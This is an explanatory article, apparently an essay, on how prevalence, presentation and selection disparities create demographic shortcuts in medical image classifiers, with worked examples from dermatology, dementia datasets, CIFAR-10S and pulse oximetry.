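| half of the ill, all of the well | 80 | 80 | 20 | 720 | 11% | 0.50 |
| half of those with the feature, all of the others | 80 | 40 | 40 | 720 | 14% | 0.67 |

Removing half of the second group at random creates no shortcut. A model may still perform poorly on a group if it has few examples of that group to learn from, but this problem is separate from shortcut learning.

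If half of the ill people in the second group are missing from the dataset, the chance that a person with the feature is ill falls to 50% in that group and stays at 67% in the first. Group membership then helps to predict the label, although it does not influence the disease. This affects a model in the same way as any other prevalence disparity.

Selection on $A$ and $Y$ opens the path $X_A \leftarrow A \rightarrow S \leftarrow Y$. If the labels are always right, the result is the same as for selection on $A$ and $Z$. If they contain errors, selection also changes how the labels relate to the disease. Suppose again that doctors miss 30% of illnesses in both groups, so that of the 200 ill people in the second group, 140 are labelled ill and 60 are labelled healthy. If half of that group's positive labels are then discarded, 70 ill people with the right label and 60 with the wrong one remain.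 The second group's ill people are now labelled correctly 54% of the time, compared with 70% in the first group, as if doctors had missed more illnesses in the second group.

Selection on $A$ and $X_Z$ works differently. It might occur if one group's clinic sent fewer images with the feature to the dataset, without knowing who was ill. The path is

$$X_A \leftarrow A \rightarrow S \leftarrow X_Z \leftarrow Z \rightarrow Y$$

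Selection opens the collider at $S$, but $X_Z$ is the middle of a chain on this path, and holding it fixed blocks the path again. The last row of the table confirms this. People with the feature are equally likely to be ill in both groups, and so are people without it (40 of 760).

This dataset still has two disparities by the definitions. The share of ill people is 14% in the second group and 20% in the first, and the feature appears in 67% of the second group's ill members (80 of 120) instead of 80%. The two differences cancel exactly. Jones and colleagues claim that selection can cause any of the three disparities, and that each one makes the best decision rule depend on sensitive information. This claim therefore needs a qualification. Selection on the group and the look of the disease produces a presentation disparity, but it produces a shortcut only if $Z$ or $Y$ also affects selection.

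Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, studied the related question of whether the best possible model for a selected dataset is still right for the whole population. They found, similarly, that the model is still right if its inputs d-separate selection from the label. A model that receives both the features and the group therefore remains valid if selection depends only on those inputs. If selection depends on the group and the label together, the same score can mean different things in different groups of the full population.

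Selection on the label alone is an intermediate case. Because ill people are rare, researchers often include more of them than a random sample would contain. If the invented dataset left out half of the well people in both groups, 80% of the people with the feature in each group would be ill. Nothing connects $A$ to the selection, so there is no shortcut, but a model trained on these data would overestimate everyone's risk in the real population. Pfohl and colleagues found that, under this kind of selection, scores keep the same meaning across groups but no longer match the true frequencies.

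### Are there only three?

The list is complete only in the sense that the graph has five variables and $A$ can have just three arrows besides the one to $X_A$. In the 2024 paper, Jones and colleagues describe the resulting graphs as the simplest that violate the no-bias condition. Graphs with other arrows or more variables can also violate it, although many of these cases closely resemble one of the three.

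**Arrows into the attribute.** Disease may affect some attributes, such as which hospital treats a person, but not others, such as age. A specialist centre receives sicker patients, so the arrow can run from $Z$ to $A$. The path $X_A \leftarrow A \leftarrow Z \rightarrow Y$ is then open, and the data look the same as in a prevalence disparity. A hidden common cause of $A$ and $Z$ has the same effect. Pfohl and colleagues avoid the question of direction by assuming that hidden factors affecting health are distributed differently across groups, rather than treating group membership as a cause.

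In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones and colleagues write that any causal pathway linking $A$ to $Z$, $X_Z$ or $Y$ violates the condition, which is slightly too broad because an arrow from $X_Z$ to $A$ does not. Suppose a clinic refers patients to one of two hospitals based only on how their lesions look, and the hospital then takes the photograph. The path $X_A \leftarrow A \leftarrow X_Z \leftarrow Z \rightarrow Y$ is blocked at $X_Z$. The hospital's marks on the photograph would be associated with malignancy, but they would not help someone who could see the lesion predict it.

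**An arrow from the sensitive features to the label.** Skin pigmentation may influence an annotator looking at the photograph, which gives $X_A \rightarrow Y$. No variable lies between the two, so nothing can block the path. The attribute affects the label through the image, along $A \rightarrow X_A \rightarrow Y$, and people with the same condition receive different labels depending on their group. This fits the definition of an annotation disparity, even though the graph has no direct arrow from $A$ to $Y$.

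**Hidden causes of both sets of features.** A badly exposed photograph can change the apparent colour of both the lesion and the skin around it. If $U$ is the exposure, the graph contains the path

$$X_A \leftarrow U \rightarrow X_Z \leftarrow Z \rightarrow Y$$

which is open once $X_Z$ is held fixed. Jones and colleagues mention hidden causes of this kind in a footnote. They regard the structure as nearly identical to a presentation disparity and expect the same conclusions to apply, but warn that it may be harder to detect and correct because, unlike $A$, nobody has recorded $U$. There is also a difference in what the model learns. In this example, pale skin suggests that the photograph is overexposed and that the lesion is darker than it looks. The model uses sensitive features, but not as a substitute for the patient's race, and using them may be the right thing to do.

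**Features that depend on both the disease and the attribute.** Schrouff and colleagues divide the input into three parts: one linked only to the label, one linked only to the attribute, and an entangled part linked to both. In wildlife photographs, these could be the animal's shape, the background, and the colour of its fur, which varies with the habitat. The researchers also built an artificial example in which the task was to tell high handwritten digits from low ones. A strip of coloured noise in the image had one colour if the label or the attribute was 1, and another if both were 0. The colour therefore reveals the label completely when the attribute is 0 and gives no information about it when the attribute is 1.

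Jones and colleagues include such an interaction feature, $X_{A \wedge Z}$, among their further examples of bias. It is a collider on the path

$$X_A \leftarrow A \rightarrow X_{A \wedge Z} \leftarrow Z \rightarrow Y$$

Taken literally, the no-bias condition still holds, because it fixes only $X_Z$, which leaves the path blocked. But a real model receives the whole image, including the interaction feature, which opens the path. The mismatch disappears if $X_Z$ is defined to include everything in the image that the disease affects. The interaction feature is then part of $X_Z$, so the arrow from $A$ to that feature is an arrow from $A$ to $X_Z$, and the case becomes an ordinary presentation disparity.

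**Tasks in which the image causes the label.** All three derivations assume that the label comes from the disease, as shown by the arrow from $Z$ to $Y$. The most important exception is a causal task, in which someone assigns the label by looking at the image, so the order is $Z \rightarrow X_Z \rightarrow Y$. Jones and colleagues suggest that this order may better describe image segmentation, in which annotators outline structures such as tumours on the image.

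An arrow from $A$ to $X_Z$ then does not violate the no-bias condition. It creates the path $X_A \leftarrow A \rightarrow X_Z \rightarrow Y$, where $X_Z$ is the middle of a chain, so holding $X_Z$ fixed blocks the path. An arrow from $A$ to $Z$ does not violate the condition either, since the path $X_A \leftarrow A \rightarrow Z \rightarrow X_Z \rightarrow Y$ also passes through $X_Z$. Only an arrow from $A$ to $Y$ still creates a shortcut, when annotators judge the same features differently depending on the group. Jones and colleagues include this among their further examples.

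Suppose annotators give a positive label to 67% of images with the feature and 5% of images without it, regardless of the person's group. If 24% of the first group and 48% of the second have the feature, about 20% of the first group and 35% of the second receive positive labels. Despite these differences, knowing a person's group doesn't help predict the label once the feature is known. In a dataset labelled by biopsy, similar differences between groups would usually create a shortcut.

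Pfohl and colleagues found the same asymmetry. Among their graphs without selection, there is only one where knowing the group doesn't help predict the label once the input is known. In that graph, the input causes the label and the groups differ only in their inputs. Their condition, $Y \perp A \mid X$, differs slightly from the no-bias condition. It concerns whether being told the group would improve predictions made from the whole input, whereas the no-bias condition concerns whether traces of the group within the input are useful for prediction. If an image reveals the group perfectly, being told the group adds nothing, even in a dataset with a strong shortcut.

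If annotators also know the patient's history or test results, the disease affects the label by a path that bypasses the image. Holding $X_Z$ fixed then no longer blocks every path, so differences in prevalence and presentation can create shortcuts again.

Jones and colleagues say that their list is not exhaustive. It covers tasks in which the label comes from the disease and a single causal pathway connects the attribute to the task. Real datasets may contain several pathways at once, which can reinforce or cancel each other, as the example of selection on the feature shows. Jia, Guo and colleagues (2026) count four pathways in *CIPHER* because they trace how the attribute affects the image, rather than how it becomes informative about the label.

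### Which pathways should remain

A dataset can violate the no-bias condition without being unfair. Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people, and a model that did not use signs of age in a brain scan would diagnose it less accurately. Under the deployment rule, a pathway is probably unfair only if it would not exist in an unbiased setting.

In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones and colleagues define a fair model as one that would classify perfectly in that setting. No model could meet this standard in the invented dataset, because a third of the people with the feature are healthy. In 2025, Jones and Glocker relaxed the definition to require only the best possible performance in that setting.

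Whether the pathways are fair affects how developers should train and test a model. If all of them are fair, the deployment data should resemble the training data, so ordinary training and testing are appropriate. If some are unfair, performance on held-out data can be misleading. Jones and colleagues apply the same reasoning to conflicting measures of fairness, many of which can be understood as assuming different unbiased datasets. When all pathways are fair, they recommend measures such as equal opportunity, which requires a model to detect the same share of ill people in every group. When some are unfair, they favour measures such as demographic parity, which requires the same share of positive predictions in every group. Demographic parity makes most sense if the groups would have equal rates of disease in the unbiased setting.

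Schrouff and colleagues express a similar idea mathematically. Instead of one imagined dataset, they consider a whole family of possible deployment settings, in which the undesired links may change in any way while everything else stays the same. For a task in which the label causes the image and an unwanted association links the label to the attribute, the family consists of all distributions of the form

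$$P'(A, Y, X_Z, X_A) = P(Y)\,P'(A \mid Y)\,P(X_Z \mid Y)\,P(X_A \mid A)$$

where $P'(A \mid Y)$ can be anything and the other terms keep their values from the training data. A model that relies only on $X_Z$ has the same average error in every one of these settings, because that error depends only on $P(Y)$ and $P(X_Z \mid Y)$. A model that also relies on $X_A$ may do better in some settings and much worse in others.

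Jones and colleagues call their own rule a simplistic guide. It combines a prediction about whether a pathway will persist with a moral judgement about whether it should. If one group has poor access to clinics and nobody expects that to change, the pathway will still exist when the model is in use, but few people would call it fair. Conversely, a difference between two hospitals' scanners may disappear when one of them buys new equipment, even though the difference was not unfair to anyone. The word "unbiased" in the rule settles the first case only for readers who already know that unequal access is a bias. Perhaps for this reason, Jones and colleagues add two questions: whether a known biological mechanism explains the difference, and whether a medical ethicist would consider it appropriate to use the sensitive information.

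Even a single arrow can contain both fair and unfair pathways. Jones and colleagues give the example of a chest X-ray dataset in which more men than women have a disease because of some combination of physiology, demographics and past inequalities in healthcare. The physiological part of the difference would remain in an unbiased setting but the part due to inequality would not, so a fair model should use only some of the association between sex and disease. In 2023, they knew of no image analysis method that could handle fair and unfair mechanisms at once.

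## Prevalence disparities

A prevalence disparity, in which $P(Z \mid A)$ differs between groups, connects the sensitive features to the label by the path

$$X_A \leftarrow A \rightarrow Z \rightarrow Y$$

Conditioning on the task-relevant features $X_Z$ does not block this path, because they branch off from it at $Z$ and are only evidence about the disease. Conditioning on $Z$ itself would block the path, but a model cannot do that because it has to predict $Z$.

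### Group membership as a base rate

In the invented dataset, each group had 1,000 people, of whom 20% were ill. The feature appeared in 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people. Now suppose that only 10% of group 1 are ill and nothing else changes.

| | Ill, with feature | Well, with feature | $P(Y=1 \mid \text{feature})$ | $P(Y=1 \mid \text{no feature})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 160 | 80 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
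| Group 1 | 80 | 90 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Both together | 240 | 170 | 0.59 | 0.04 |

A model that cannot tell the groups apart gives everyone with the feature a 59% chance of being ill, which is too low for group 0 and too high for group 1.

Bayes' rule shows where the group comes in. It is easiest to read in terms of odds, the probability of being ill divided by the probability of being well:

$$\frac{P(Z=1 \mid x_Z, a)}{P(Z=0 \mid x_Z, a)} = \frac{P(x_Z \mid Z=1)}{P(x_Z \mid Z=0)} \times \frac{P(Z=1 \mid a)}{P(Z=0 \mid a)}$$

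The first factor on the right is the strength of the evidence in the image. It is 0.8/0.1 = 8 for both groups because the disease looks the same in both. The second factor is the prior odds, meaning the odds of disease before anyone looks at the image. Only this factor differs between the groups, at 1 to 4 in group 0 and 1 to 9 in group 1. Multiplying by 8 gives odds of 2 (a probability of 67%) in group 0 and 8/9 (47%) in group 1.

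An image may only roughly indicate a person's group. If the sensitive features point to the right group 80% of the time, then 12% of the people who look like members of group 1 are ill, and the feature raises their risk to 52%. The model therefore learns a mix of the groups' base rates.

The stronger the evidence in the image, the less the base rate matters. If the feature appeared in 99% of the ill and 0.1% of the well, the two groups' risks would be 99.6% and 99.1%. Group membership therefore matters most when the image is ambiguous and makes no difference when the image fully determines the diagnosis.

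### Calibration and error rates

Pfohl and colleagues study calibration in this same situation, which they call "label shift". A model is calibrated for a group if, for example, 30% of the group's members who receive a score of 30% are ill. Under label shift, the best model that ignores the group is miscalibrated within groups, as with the 59% above, but it has the same error rates in every group at any cut-off. The best model that uses the group is calibrated for each group, but its error rates generally differ between groups. An image classifier ignores the group in this sense only if it does not use $X_A$.

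They checked this in a simulation in which 50% of one group and 10% of the other had a positive label. For someone whose features were equally typical of positive and negative cases, the true risk was their group's prevalence, 50% or 10%, while a model that didn't use the group should estimate 30%. Across their simulations, models that used the group were calibrated and generally predicted better wherever the group carried extra information. But using the group often raised either sensitivity (the share of positive cases detected) or specificity (the share of negative cases correctly cleared) while lowering the other.

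That trade-off can be severe. With a cut-off of 50% in the invented dataset, the blind model flags everyone with the feature and detects 80% of the ill people in each group. The model that uses group membership flags nobody in group 1, because the highest risk there is 47%, so it misses all 100 ill people. It still makes fewer mistakes in that group than the blind model, which makes 110 by missing 20 ill people and raising 90 false alarms. Few doctors would accept this, but the problem is the cut-off, which treats a missed illness as no worse than a false alarm. At a cut-off of 40%, both models flag the same people.

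### When the disparity disappears in deployment

Suppose the difference in prevalence existed only in the training data, and 20% of both groups are ill where the model is used. A model that has learned the training base rates still estimates the risk for members of group 1 with the feature at 47%, when the true figure is 67%. With a cut-off of 50%, it misses all 200 ill people in group 1 but only 40 of the 200 in group 0.

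A model overdiagnoses a group if ill people are overrepresented in that group's training data. If 40% of group 1 were ill in the training data, the model would estimate its members' risk at 84% with the feature and 13% without it, instead of 67% and 5%. A clinic that ordered further tests for anyone with an estimated risk above 10% would test every member of group 1.

Hiding the group from the model solves only part of the problem. The blind model treats both groups alike, but it learned from data in which 15% of people were ill, so its estimate of 59% is now too low for everyone. Correct probabilities require the base rate of the population where the model is used.

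Selection can produce such errors systematically. In another simulation, Pfohl and colleagues kept 80% of the negative cases in both groups, but only 50% of the positive cases in one group and 25% in the other. The best model for the selected data understates the true odds by a factor of 1.6 in the first group and 3.2 in the second. A person with a true risk of 50% would receive a score of 38% in the first group and 24% in the second.

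Jones and colleagues suggest that an unfair prevalence disparity may disappear with infinite data or targeted data collection. Targeted collection can correct the base rates, but more data of the same kind generally cannot. With a million people in each group instead of a thousand, the risk learned for members of group 1 with the feature would still be 47%. Unlimited data would solve the problem only if the image fully determined the diagnosis, because the base rate would then be irrelevant.

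### Alzheimer's disease and access to dermatology

Jones and colleagues compare two prediction tasks to show that the same graph can require opposite responses. One is to predict patient outcomes from brain scans, where age is a recognised risk factor for Alzheimer's disease. The other is to predict biopsy results from photographs in the dermatology dataset described earlier, where access to a clinic varied by race.

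The link between age and dementia is strong and will still be there when the model is in use. In five US cohorts described in *Lifetime risk of incident dementia and incident mild cognitive impairment* (2026), 3% of dementia cases among white participants occurred before age 75, 27% between 75 and 84, and 70% at 85 or older. The same ambiguous scan should therefore cause more concern in a patient of 88 than in one of 65. Jones and colleagues conclude that developers should encourage a model to use signs of age in the scan.

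The dermatology example is hypothetical, but there is evidence of unequal access. The review *Etiologies of Melanoma Development and Prevention Measures* cites a study in which 49% of white people and 5% of people from minorities had ever had a full-body skin examination by a physician.

Unequal access to care can lead a model to overestimate or underestimate a group's risk. If members of one group see a dermatologist only about alarming lesions, an unusually large share of their biopsies will be malignant, and the model will overestimate their risk. Doctors' decisions can have the opposite effect. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* reports an experiment in which 296 dermatologists said whether they would refer patients for a biopsy. They referred two common, non-life-threatening conditions more often in dark skin than in light skin, and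 a rare, potentially deadly skin lymphoma less often. A dataset built from such referrals would contain too few malignant cases among patients with dark skin, so a model trained on it would underestimate their risk.

Melanoma is more common in fair skin, so access to care does not explain the whole difference between racial groups. *Educational Intervention and Melanoma Prognosis in Black People* gives an incidence of one per 100,000 among Black Americans between 2011 and 2015. It also reports that doctors found the cancer before it had spread in 55% of Black patients and 78% of white patients, which suggests that Black patients are diagnosed later. If a developer balanced a melanoma dataset so that every skin tone had the same rate of disease, a model trained on it would overestimate the risk for patients with dark skin.

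### A dementia dataset with the opposite pattern from the population

The National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC) pools records from research centres across the United States. *Racial disparities seen in Alzheimer's disease diagnoses* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2021) reports that 26.8% of Black participants and 36.1% of white participants had a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia at their first visit. Black participants thus had 35% lower odds of a diagnosis.

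Studies of the general population find the reverse, with dementia more common among Black people than white people. A fact sheet from the Alzheimer's Impact Movement, an advocacy group, puts the prevalence among Americans aged 71 and older at 21.3% for Black people and 11.2% for white people. OPEN MINDS's *Dementia Prevalence & Incidence Remained Higher Among Black Adults* summarises research in which dementia was 1.5 to 1.9 times as common among Black older adults in every survey from 2000 to 2016. The review *Ethnic Differences in Dementia Risk* found a smaller gap in new cases, with a pooled rate 1.33 times as high in Black groups as in white ones.

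How people join the NACC dataset probably explains part of the reversal. Chan, Dodge and colleagues (2025), in *Comparable performance of the NACC Uniform Data Set version 3 neuropsychological test*, describe the participants as "a referral-based or volunteer case series" rather than a representative sample. They analysed 14,389 people who had at most very mild impairment when they joined. Health professionals had referred 53% of the white participants but only 35% of the African American participants. More of the African American participants came on their own initiative or through relatives and friends. Doctors tend to refer people who already have symptoms, and 61% of the African American participants were cognitively normal when they joined, compared with 54% of the white participants.

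*Differences in referral source across racial and ethnic groups* (Chan, Lane and colleagues, 2025) found the same difference in referrals among 48,330 NACC participants, after adjusting for age, education and severity of impairment. Black and Asian participants were also less likely to have had an MRI scan, so building an imaging dataset from these records would mean selecting patients a second time. Among those who had a scan, referral sources did not differ significantly between racial groups, although this sample was much smaller. The distortion in an imaging dataset could therefore differ from that in the full records.

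Selection may not explain the whole gap. The Association of Health Care Journalists also reports that Black participants had higher rates of cognitive impairment, particularly in processing speed, executive function and language. If doctors missed dementia in some of them, the dataset also has an annotation disparity. But low test scores don't prove that doctors missed dementia. Chan, Dodge and colleagues found that African American participants had lower initial scores, but their scores did not decline at a significantly different rate. On 11 of the 14 measures, three more years of education would offset at least half of the initial gap in scores. The published figures do not show how much of the reversal is due to selection and how much to diagnosis.

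This difference in base rates could greatly change a model's predictions. Suppose a Black patient and a white patient have the same scan, the scan is equally strong evidence for both, and the white patient's risk is 50%. The Black patient's risk would then be 39% under NACC's base rates, but 68% under the population figures for people over 70. The comparison is rough because NACC also includes younger people. NACC's rates might suit a memory clinic whose patients arrive by the same routes as NACC's participants, but they would be badly wrong for screening the general population.

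### When to give a model the attribute

If a difference in prevalence is real and will persist, using the attribute makes predictions more accurate for every group. A model may already infer the attribute from the image. If it cannot do so accurately, Jones and colleagues suggest supplying the attribute as an extra input or training a separate classifier for each group. They compare this to how doctors use a patient's risk factors as well as the scan.

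If a difference in prevalence between groups comes from how people were selected for the dataset, giving the model the sensitive attribute makes the problem worse, because the model can then apply the wrong base rates more precisely. Leaving the attribute out of the inputs is not enough, because the model may still infer it from the image. Developers therefore have to correct the data or stop the model from using the sensitive features.

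The hardest cases are real differences in prevalence with unjust causes. The Alzheimer's Impact Movement attributes the higher prevalence of dementia among Black Americans largely to health conditions and the effects of marginalisation. A model that ignored this difference would underestimate the risk of the people those injustices harmed. However, the pathway from race to dementia is unfair if pathways are judged by whether they would exist in an unbiased setting.

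Better measurements can sometimes avoid the choice. In the sample that Chan, Dodge and colleagues studied, 68% of African American participants and 39% of white participants had high blood pressure, and 27% and 10% had diabetes. If race affected dementia only through a set of measured conditions $H$, the path would be

$$X_A \leftarrow A \rightarrow H \rightarrow Z \rightarrow Y$$

and a model that received $H$ would gain nothing from race, because holding $H$ fixed blocks the chain. The fact sheet mentions studies that found no difference in Alzheimer's prevalence after adjusting for health and socioeconomic risk factors. Few datasets record enough of these factors to replace race in this way. NACC added a set of 38 questions on matters such as finances, transport and discrimination only in January 2025.

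## Presentation disparities

Two groups can have the same rate of disease and still need different decision rules, because the disease may look different in each. In a presentation disparity, $P(X_Z \mid Z, A)$ depends on $A$, and the path from the sensitive features to the label is

$$X_A \leftarrow A \rightarrow X_Z \leftarrow Z \rightarrow Y$$

The collider at $X_Z$ blocks this path unless a classifier conditions on $X_Z$, as every useful classifier does to detect disease. The sensitive features therefore help predict the label only in combination with $X_Z$, whereas in a prevalence disparity they predict it on their own.

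### A shortcut that label rates do not reveal

Suppose that 20% of each group in the invented dataset is ill, and that the feature still appears in 10% of healthy people. It also still appears in 80% of ill people in group 0, but in only 40% of ill people in group 1.

| | Ill, with feature | Well, with feature | Ill, without | Well, without | $P(Y=1 \mid \text{feature})$ | $P(Y=1 \mid \text{no feature})$ |
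|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 160 | 80 | 40 | 720 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Group 1 | 80 | 80 | 120 | 720 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Both together | 240 | 160 | 160 | 1,440 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Each group has 200 positive labels among 1,000 people, so comparing label rates would show no difference, and reweighting the examples to equalise those rates would change nothing. But a person's group does help predict their label once we know whether they have the feature.

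In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the prior odds of illness are now 1 to 4 in both groups, but the presence and absence of the feature are both weaker evidence in group 1. Its presence multiplies the odds by 8 in group 0 (0.8/0.1) but only by 4 in group 1 (0.4/0.1). Its absence multiplies them by 0.22 in group 0 (0.2/0.9) and by 0.67 in group 1 (0.6/0.9).

Belonging to group 1 therefore lowers the risk for people with the feature and raises it for people without it. These effects cancel across the whole group, so the association disappears from the overall rates. A model has to learn to use the feature differently in each group. Raising or lowering a whole group's scores would not work here, although it can handle a prevalence disparity, which moves everyone's risk in the same direction.

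The consequences depend on the cut-off. Suppose a clinic orders further tests for anyone whose estimated risk is above 12%. A model that cannot distinguish the groups gives everyone without the feature a risk of 10%, so the clinic misses 40 ill people in group 0 and 120 in group 1. A model that uses the group gives people in group 1 without the feature a risk of 14%, so the clinic tests all of group 1. It finds every ill person in that group, but also tests 800 healthy people.

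### Breast density and ultrasound referral

In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones and colleagues use breast cancer as their example of a fair presentation disparity. The disease looks different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density. Dense tissue looks white on a mammogram, as tumours do, so the same tumour is harder to see in denser breasts. This difference will persist wherever a model is used, so Jones and colleagues consider ordinary training appropriate, as for other fair pathways. Real data would also contain a large prevalence disparity, since breast cancer is much rarer in men.

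In the unfair example, doctors in different places refer patients for ultrasound scans at different stages of a disease because their referral policies differ. Where doctors refer patients early, fewer of those with the disease have obvious signs. A model trained in the ordinary way can recognise each location from marks that the scanners there leave on the image, and it learns to read the same signs differently in each place.

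If every location then adopted the same policy, what the model had learned would be wrong. If the ill members of group 1 now had the feature as often as those of group 0, the model would still estimate the risk for group 1's members at 50% with the feature and 14% without it, but the true figures would be 67% and 5%. One estimate is too low and the other too high, so correcting the base rate cannot fix both. Fixing them requires new information about how the disease looks. Jones and colleagues thought it unclear whether any general method other than collecting better data could correct an unfair presentation disparity.

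Recording the delay before each scan might help, just as recorded health conditions might replace race in predicting dementia, but only if the delay does not depend on the disease. It probably does, because doctors tend to refer patients with alarming symptoms sooner. The delay would then be a collider, affected by both location and disease.

### Why equal accuracy is a poor test

At a cut-off of 40%, both models in the example flag everyone who has the feature. They detect 80% of the ill people in group 0 and 40% of those in group 1. Their accuracy is 88% in group 0 and 80% in group 1, and no rule based on this feature can be more accurate in either group. The gap exists because the images contain less information about illness in group 1.

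Developers could equalise the detection rates by ignoring the feature in half of group 0's images. They would then miss another 80 ill people in group 0 and find no additional ones in group 1. In their 2024 paper, Jones and colleagues point out that methods which enforce equality between groups often do so by worsening performance for some or all of them, an effect called "levelling down".

Pfohl and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the best possible models. They call it "presentation shift" when the label is equally common in every group but $P(X \mid Y)$ differs. The best model that ignores the group can be expected to have equal error rates across groups under label shift, but not under presentation shift. Under presentation shift, the best model that uses the group cannot be expected to have equal error rates either.

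They show that the spread of the best risk scores explains the gap. In the example, group 0's scores are 67% and 5%, while group 1's are 50% and 14%, which are closer to the base rate of 20% and so less decisive. Comparing people from different groups who have the same score removes this difference, and an evaluation can check whether such people are equally likely to be ill. But a useless model that gave everyone a score of 20% would pass this check, because it would be right on average in both groups.

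A model can score higher on one group without serving that group better. Jones and colleagues mention chest X-ray data in which doctors diagnose one sex later, when the disease looks more severe. A model tested on such data may detect the disease more often in patients of that sex, but its higher detection rate would be weak evidence of how well it finds early disease in them.

An accuracy gap still matters, because missed illnesses harm Group 1's patients whether the cause is poor training or an uninformative image. The gap is not proof that a disease is inherently harder to see in one group, since too few training examples could produce the same figures. But if the image is the problem, changing the training will achieve little, and the remedy is a better scan or a different test.

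### A possible hidden disparity in CIFAR-10S

Jones and colleagues suspect that presentation disparities explain some puzzling failures of methods meant to reduce bias. Their example is CIFAR-10S, which later papers often shorten to CIFAR-S. Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) built this benchmark in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, with 5,000 training images per class. Colour served as the sensitive attribute. In five classes, they left 95% of the training images in colour and converted the rest to greyscale, and they did the reverse in the other five. They tested on every image in the standard test set twice, once in colour and once in greyscale, so that colour no longer predicted the class.

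This is a prevalence disparity by design. Each of the mostly coloured classes makes up 19% of the coloured training images but 1% of the grey ones. An ordinary network learned these base rates and tended to mistake coloured test images for the mostly coloured classes. It classified 89.0% of the coloured test images correctly, compared with 93.0% for a network trained only on greyscale images.

Wang and colleagues then tried adversarial training, in which a second network learns to predict the sensitive attribute from the classifier's internal features while the classifier learns features that make this prediction fail. Two versions of the method had lower average accuracy over the coloured and grey test images (83.8% and 84.1%) than ordinary training (88.5%). Some information about colour also remained in the features, since a separate classifier could use them to distinguish coloured from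 grey images 99.0% of the time before adversarial training and 78.2% of the time afterwards.

Equal accuracy across groups can also be misleading. One adversarially trained network scored 83.8% on coloured images and 83.9% on grey ones, while the ordinary network scored 89.0% and 88.0%. The adversarial network is fairer if judged by the gap between groups, but it is less accurate on both. The most accurate method in the comparison, which averaged 92.0%, used colour during training. It trained separate classifiers for coloured and grey images on top of a shared network, then added their scores.

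Wang and colleagues argued that the failure occurred because useful features can also reveal the attribute. For example, a loan applicant who has worked as a nurse is probably a woman, but a bank still needs the employment history. To test this explanation, they trained a network on coloured images only, so there was no link between colour and class for it to learn. A simple classifier could still use the network's features to tell coloured from grey images 82% of the time.

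Jones and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, which is that converting an image to greyscale changes how the object looks as well as marking the group. For example, a frog's green skin helps to identify it in a colour photograph, but the green is lost in greyscale. CIFAR-10S would then contain a presentation disparity as well as the intended prevalence disparity, and a network could not discard information about whether an image is in colour without damaging the features it needs to recognise the object.

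The conjecture is plausible, but the published results do not settle it. Colour seems to help recognition a little, since a network trained entirely on coloured images classified 95.1% of the coloured test images correctly, about two points more than the one trained on grey images. In another version of the benchmark, Wang and colleagues replaced the grey images with photographs of the same classes from a different collection, ImageNet. Adversarial training again did worse, with accuracies of 74.1% and 73.1%, against 79.4% for ordinary training. But objects also look different in the two collections, so this version cannot separate the two explanations either. A better test would mark the group without changing the object, for example with a coloured border. The conjecture also seems somewhat at odds with 2024 experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which removing sensitive information helped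 most under presentation disparities, though those experiments created the disparities by blurring medical images.

### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

Researchers have directly measured a disparity in pulse oximeters that can be interpreted as a presentation disparity, although Jones and colleagues do not discuss this case. A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger and uses the amount of light the tissue absorbs to estimate how much of the blood's haemoglobin carries oxygen. Measuring the exact value requires a sample of arterial blood. In the causal graph, $Z$ is hypoxaemia (low blood oxygen), $X_Z$ is the oximeter's reading, and $A$ is skin colour.

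An animal experiment supports the arrow from $A$ to $X_Z$. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* reports that in live pigs, pigmented skin made red-light absorption less sensitive to changes in oxygen, which weakened the signal that oximeters use. Differences in health or medical care between racial groups cannot explain this.

The best-known figures for patients come from a study by Sjoding and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, reports that when an oximeter read 92% to 96%, the true value was below 88% in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients. These figures show how far doctors can trust a reassuring reading, but they do not isolate a presentation disparity, because they also depend on how common hypoxaemia is in each group.

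In the invented dataset, 14% of people without the feature are ill in group 1, compared with 5% in group 0. Higher prevalence alone could produce the same 14%. If 43% of a group were ill, and illness showed exactly as it does in group 0, 14% of those without the feature would be ill. The systematic review *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation* raises this difficulty about the oximetry literature. Studies divide the number of hidden cases of hypoxaemia by different totals, and nobody knows whether hypoxaemia was equally common among their Black and white patients. Of the 18 retrospective clinical studies in the review, 17 found some inaccuracy related to ethnicity.

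Measuring $P(X_Z \mid Z, A)$ means comparing readings at the same true oxygen level. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) did this for five models of fingertip oximeter that the National Health Service in England had supplied to COVID patients at home. They compared 11,018 readings from 903 critically ill adults with blood samples taken at the same time. They measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer, which records the colour of light the skin reflects, rather than relying on ethnicity.

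| | Darker skin | Lighter skin |
|---|---|---|
| Average reading | 0.6 to 1.5 points higher | |
| Reading above 94% when the true value was 92% or lower | 7.6% to 62.2% | 1.2% to 26.9% |

Across the five devices, patients with darker skin were 2.3 to 7.1 times as likely to receive a falsely reassuring reading. A difference of about one point in the average matters this much because the thresholds are close together. The home scheme told patients to seek medical help at 94% and to go to an emergency department at 92%. False alarms were less common in patients with darker skin. Martin and colleagues studied ventilated patients in intensive care, so the exact rates may differ for people at home.

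If readings were too high by a fixed amount, a program that knew the patient's skin tone could subtract the error and detect hypoxaemia equally well in everyone, but no program can subtract random error. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of US veterans' hospitals, found that readings from Black patients had both a larger systematic error and more random error than those from white patients. Even an ideal correction would therefore probably leave hypoxaemia harder to detect in Black patients, and closing that part of the gap would require a better device.

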